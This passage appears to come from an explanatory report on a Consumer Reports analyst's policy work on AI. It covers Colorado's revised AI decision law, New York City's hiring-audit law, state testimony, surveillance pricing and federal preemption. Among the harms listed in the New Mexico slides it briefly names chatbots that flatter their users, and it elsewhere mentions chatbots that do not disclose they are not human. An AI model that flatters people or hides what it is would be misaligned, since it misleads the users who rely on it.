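
The attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. His office issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26.

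The main dispute is again about which decisions the law covers. The new law applies when software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Under the October draft, the state would presume this whenever the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the decision was consistent with it. A company could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer had independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw objected that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation" and weakens the incentive to have a human review anything. The point about causation is correct, but the employer has the records of how it reached the decision and the applicant doesn't, so it is reasonable to make the employer produce them.

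Crenshaw also opposed requirements to name each source of personal data and to give people their final scores, which could help someone reverse-engineer a fraud model. By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay argued that the draft would still let deployers evade responsibility, EPIC reported. CR did not sign their comments.

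Business groups asked for more time to comply at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months after the final rules. Weiser's office promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw is right that this promise doesn't bind future enforcement decisions, and Weiser leaves office in January. Federal officials may also interfere. The FTC has proposed a policy statement that suggests federal law may preempt even the new statute, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026).

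### The new law against CR's requests

The table compares SB 26-189 with what CR and its allies asked for in 2024 and what CR asked of legislators generally in 2025.

| Request | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|
| Testing for bias and accuracy | Not required. Developers must disclose the limitations they know about. |
| Ban on discriminatory systems | No new ban. Existing discrimination law still applies. |
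| Notice before a decision | Yes, but a general public notice is enough. |
| Explanation people can act on | Partly. Much depends on the final rules. |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes, but not of scores, predictions or opinions. |
| Appeal to a human | Only where "commercially reasonable". |
| Narrower exemptions | Mixed. |
| Limits on trade secret claims | No, but a company must tell people that it is withholding something. |
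| Rulemaking by the attorney general | Yes, and mandatory for explanations and consumer rights. |
| Private suits or well-funded public enforcement | No private suits, and little new money. |

The loss of testing matters most. A developer that has never checked its program for bias may have no known bias to disclose, so the law gives it little reason to check. Individual rights can't fully replace a test, because one rejected applicant can't see that a program rejects women more often than men.

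CR got much of what it wanted on the exemption for "narrow procedural tasks". The phrase remains, but it no longer covers software that makes a prediction about someone or materially influences a consequential decision, so a résumé scorer can't easily qualify. A program that only summarizes résumés for a human is still exempt, even though a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification could keep them from getting the job. The law no longer covers decisions about legal services. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate law on insurance algorithms count as compliant, and most health care providers in the state need only give patients a general notice, except when they make employment or financial assistance decisions. Most of the law would therefore not apply to the hospital programs that CR cites as examples of bias and inaccuracy.

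The new law also lacks the well-funded public enforcement that CR would have accepted instead of private suits. For the fiscal year that ends in June 2027, legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190 for it, assuming the department would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee.

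## Advice to other legislatures and opposition to federal preemption

Gedye also advises legislators outside Colorado. On October 23, 2025, she and Matt Scherer, who had presented with her to Colorado's task force, spoke to New Mexico legislators. Their slides, *Safeguards to Ensure that Artificial Intelligence is a Net Benefit to Consumers*, are the fullest record of the advice she gives, though the claims in them are also Scherer's.

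### The New Mexico presentation

The slides start with what AI is good for, including complex searches, summaries of long documents, real-time translation and faster scientific research. Gedye and Scherer then argued that regulation helps innovation, because consumers don't trust AI much and rules against fraudulent or error-prone products would give them more reason to trust the rest. They also argued that transparency speeds up progress, since many breakthroughs came from academics who published their work and data. This second argument is weaker, because sharing research with other scientists is very different from telling a rejected tenant what a score was based on.

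They listed many possible harms, including privacy violations, bias, hacking, worse customer service, exaggerated marketing and chatbots that flatter their users, with children at particular risk. But they focused mostly on automated decision systems, which they thought often work poorly. Citing the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, they said AI was improving fast at recognizing faces and generating text, but not at predicting social outcomes or at tasks on which human judgments vary widely. Picking the best job applicant involves both problems. A program that looks for patterns in the résumés of successful workers may learn to favor applicants who resemble past hires, rather than identify those who can do the work.

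They also warned that human review can involve no real scrutiny, citing the insurer Cigna, whose doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Gedye and Scherer gave these counts of state bills:

| Subject and year | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| AI task forces, 2024 | 35 | 8 |
| Government's own use of AI, 2024 | 40 | 12 |
| Automated decisions across several sectors, 2025 | 18 | None by October |
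| Algorithmic price fixing in rental housing, 2025 | About 26 | 2 |
| Prices based on personal data, 2025 | About 13 | 1 |

The third count depends on which bills are included. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, found 33 bills similar to Colorado's law that year. Deepfake bills did far better, and by the summer of 2025, 46 states had laws on fake intimate images. According to the speaker notes, such bills sometimes passed unanimously. Bills on decision software are harder to pass because they put duties on most large employers, while few people will defend fake nude images.

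The notes also include practical advice. A task force can end up full of industry representatives, with nobody to speak for consumers or workers. A state that can't yet agree on rules for business can set high standards for the AI it buys, which may influence what companies sell to everyone else.

The list of what a bill should contain mostly matches CR's general demands. The list of what to avoid is more useful to drafters because it gives examples of wording. A law fails if it covers only systems that "autonomously make" decisions, or only those the developer "intended" for that purpose. A notice is inadequate if it mentions AI without naming the system or its data. Gedye and Scherer also warned against exemptions for trade secrets and for software with a "human in the loop", and against leaving enforcement to one overstretched office.

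### New York City's hiring law

They cited New York City's Local Law 144 as a cautionary example. The city enacted the law in 2021 and it took effect in 2023, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Employers that use covered hiring software must have it audited for bias, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. The law covers only software that effectively replaces human judgment or dominates the decision.

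An employer whose hiring manager nearly always follows a program's scores can still conclude that the law doesn't apply, on the grounds that the score is one factor among many and the manager has the final say. It then publishes no audit and doesn't tell applicants about the program, so they don't know to complain, and the city can't distinguish the employer from one that uses no software. Even if the city finds out, the maximum penalty is far smaller than what an employer could lose in a discrimination suit. An employer that suspects its software is biased may therefore prefer the risk of a fine to publishing an audit that a plaintiff could use.

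Gedye and Scherer said companies had "almost totally ignored" the law, and they linked to *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues. Low compliance is hard to prove from outside because, as Gedye and Scherer themselves said, a missing audit may mean that the employer broke the law, used the narrow definition, or had no such software. "Ignored" is therefore too strong for at least some companies.

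Better evidence on enforcement came in December 2025, two months after the presentation, when New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit that called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city's consumer protection department had found one. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

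The auditors used the same narrow definition as the city, so a more diligent department could have found more problems under the existing law. Weak enforcement therefore looks like the bigger failure. A broader definition would still help, because an employer can dispute many of those 17 instances by arguing that its software was never covered.

### Signed testimony

By the spring of 2024, lawmakers in more than ten states had introduced closely related bills on AI decisions. Gedye discussed the bills' loopholes on Politico's technology podcast in April. That month she and Scherer also published an opinion article in Politico Magazine, "Are These States About to Make a Big Mistake on AI?" (cited in Brookman, 2025, *Statement of Justin Brookman*). They appeared together on another podcast at the end of May. Her signed testimony gives the argument in more detail.

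When Connecticut's senate passed SB 2 in 2024, the bill could have become the first broad state law of this kind. Gedye said in Consumer Reports' *Connecticut’s landmark Artificial Intelligence bill clears the Senate* that this made it "critical to get it right." Colorado enacted one first. Connecticut legislators took up another SB 2 in 2025, and that February Gedye sent them testimony for Consumer Reports (2025) that offered support only if they amended the bill.

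Her best point concerned the term "substantial factor", which decided what software the bill covered. The draft covered AI only if it had altered the outcome of a decision. Gedye objected that when a recommendation is one of several factors, even the decision-maker may not know what they would have decided without it, and an attorney general is much less likely to know. She proposed covering anything "capable of altering the outcome", as Colorado's 2024 law did. That wording would cover the case of the New York hiring manager described above. It would also cover software whose advice a manager read and rejected, which would mean some extra paperwork, but the narrower wording lets companies escape the law altogether.

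She also asked Connecticut to replace the duty of reasonable care with a ban on the sale and use of discriminatory systems. Because the bill contained a presumption of care like Colorado's, a hiring program could comply with the AI law but violate employment law. This would confuse juries, and courts might start to apply the weaker standard in ordinary civil rights cases. Consumer Reports had asked for a broader duty of care on developers in earlier testimony on SB 2, so its position had hardened. If legislators kept the duty, she asked them to remove the presumption so that courts could expect more of companies as testing gets cheaper.

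The bill let companies refuse an appeal that was "not in the best interest of the consumer". Gedye objected that consumers can judge this for themselves and needn't appeal if they don't want to. Her argument is hard to rebut, except when delay might endanger someone's life or safety, an exception she allowed for.

Her New York testimony, which she signed for Consumer Reports (2024) in September 2024, is much broader. It cites a precedent for CR's most demanding request, that companies not use programs too complex to explain. Federal law already requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, and in 2022 the federal consumer finance regulator clarified that a lender can't use an algorithm that makes this impossible. She conceded that the notices lenders send are often still inadequate.

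She also explained why software is harder to test than the appliances CR is known for. Anyone can buy a washing machine and take it apart, but a software company can close a tester's account or forbid users to share their data with researchers. Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying ads on its platform, including political ads. Gedye asked for vetted researchers to be given access and for changes to anti-hacking laws, which might expose them to lawsuits. She also wanted companies to look for less discriminatory versions of their software, since there is often one that works about as well.

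Gedye has published articles on the California privacy agency's rules, but no testimony under her name is known in the state. CR itself backed two California bills on automated decisions. CR says it supported AB 2930 only after the bill's author strengthened it, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018* lists CR among that bill's supporters.

### Surveillance pricing

In 2026 her known work turned largely to surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set an individual customer's price or discount. An August 2025 position paper already listed her as CR's contact on the subject (Consumer Reports, 2025). Consumer Reports' *Surveillance Pricing* (2026) reports two state bills on the practice in 2024, 13 in 2025 and more than 40 in 2026, with laws enacted in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey.

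Gedye, by then a senior policy analyst, wrote to Maryland legislators in February 2026 about HB 895, a bill on grocery prices. Her testimony for Consumer Reports (2026) relied on an investigation of the delivery company Instacart by CR and two partners. About 400 people checked prices for the same goods from the same stores at the same time. Nearly three-quarters of the items had different prices for different shoppers, with gaps of up to 23 percent. At one Safeway in Washington, a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79.

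These findings show that Instacart charged people different prices, but not that it used personal data to set them. In her testimony, Gedye calls the pricing "experiments". A company that assigns prices at random would treat customers unequally without violating a ban on surveillance pricing. Her other examples fit the definition of surveillance pricing better. A Minnesota news site found that Target's app raised the price of a car seat by $72 once the customer was inside the store.

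Most of her letter was about drafting. She asked the legislature to:

- reuse the definition of personal data in Maryland's existing privacy law, which companies already know how to follow
- cover online grocery sales and delivery platforms, where it is easiest to show each customer a different price
- exempt price differences that reflect only the cost of serving a customer
- exempt senior, student and loyalty discounts if the store publishes the terms and gives the discount to everyone who meets them.

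The last condition closes an obvious loophole. If all discounts were exempt, a store could raise its list prices and then offer "discounts" based on what it thinks each customer will pay.

Later that year the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy that would press companies to disclose personalized prices. In a statement from Consumer Reports, Gedye welcomed the proposal but said that shoppers shouldn't have to read a disclosure for every item and that governments should ban personalized pricing. This goes further than most of her proposals on hiring and loans, which would inform people about the software but leave it in use. The difference makes sense because someone turned down for a job or a loan has a reason to study an explanation, while few shoppers would read one for every item in their cart.

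The New York City Council approved the newest ban in November 2026, according to EPIC's *Surveillance Pricing*. EPIC testified in favor of it, but Gedye had no known role.

Gedye has no known 2026 work on chatbots beyond the concerns in the New Mexico slides, and no known position on the main bills about frontier models, the largest and most powerful AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which aimed to prevent catastrophic harm from these models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Its successor, SB 53, became law and mainly requires developers to publish safety information. New York's RAISE Act goes further, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

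### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI rules into their budget bill, which would have made all of this state work largely pointless. Gedye said in a Consumer Reports statement that Congress had "long abdicated its responsibility" to address new consumer harms and now wanted to stop the states from addressing them. She said states would lose the power to act on problems including fake intimate images, threats to critical infrastructure, retaliation against whistleblowers, and chatbots that don't disclose that they aren't human. In another statement a week later, she said Congress was offering no real replacements for state safeguards, "only removing them."

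The case for a single national rule is serious. A developer sells the same model in every state, so one strict state can shape a product for the whole country, including for people who never elected its legislators. Complying with fifty sets of rules also costs a startup proportionally more than it costs Google. R Street Institute's *Don’t let the states derail America’s AI revolution* (2025) cited a bill-tracking service's count of nearly 900 AI measures less than three months into the year and warned of "compounding compliance costs." Supporters add that delay could cause the United States to lose its race with China. Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* also argues that existing laws on matters such as discrimination apply to AI, so states have little need for new ones.

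The number of bills overstates the burden, because most bills fail and many have little to do with how a company builds its products. MultiState tracked 1,102 state AI bills in 2025, and 320 of them were about deepfakes.

Gedye responded that the moratorium would block state laws without replacing them. This is a strong objection to the moratorium, but it wouldn't apply to a national law with good protections of its own. On a national law, she said only that federal lawmakers should learn from state laws and pass legislation that complements them.

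Her testimony contains better answers, though she didn't write it about the moratorium. In Connecticut, she agreed that existing laws apply to AI but pointed out that people rarely know a program was involved, so they can't gather the evidence to use those laws. Her drafting advice would also make the patchwork of state laws less of a problem. She asked Connecticut to copy Colorado's definition and Maryland to use a definition similar to those in other states' privacy laws. The New Mexico notes describe legislators across the country copying one another's bills. Copying helps only as long as the original law is kept, and Colorado has since replaced its own.

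The Senate voted 99 to 1 that summer to remove the moratorium. CR had run a petition against it and said in a release that nearly 80,000 people emailed lawmakers, though the vote was too lopsided to credit to any one campaign. In the same release, Gedye called the states "laboratories of democracy".

### Later federal efforts

Gedye's known statements on preemption date from 2025, and the objections to later developments come from others. By December 2025, supporters were again promoting a moratorium on state AI regulation. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argued that it would let AI companies lobby Washington while leaving state representatives powerless. An executive order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws, according to the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and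 Education Act*.

Proposals in Congress then began to offer something in return for preemption, which makes Gedye's 2025 objection harder to apply to them. In June 2026 the Consumer Federation of America (2026) opposed a bill that would set up federal regulation of AI and block many state protections, because it thought the federal regulation was too weak to justify losing those protections. Another draft that year was meant mainly to replace state laws on frontier models, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

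The advertising watchdog Check My Ads warned Senate Majority Leader John Thune in a letter that the draft would reach much further than that. It would bar states from regulating AI "development", and companies could argue that almost any state AI law does so, including laws on civil rights and fraud. A state attorney general with a small budget might drop a good case to avoid years of litigation over what the word means. The same risk applies to laws on decision software, Gedye's area of work, because requiring a company to test a hiring program before selling it plainly regulates how the company develops it.
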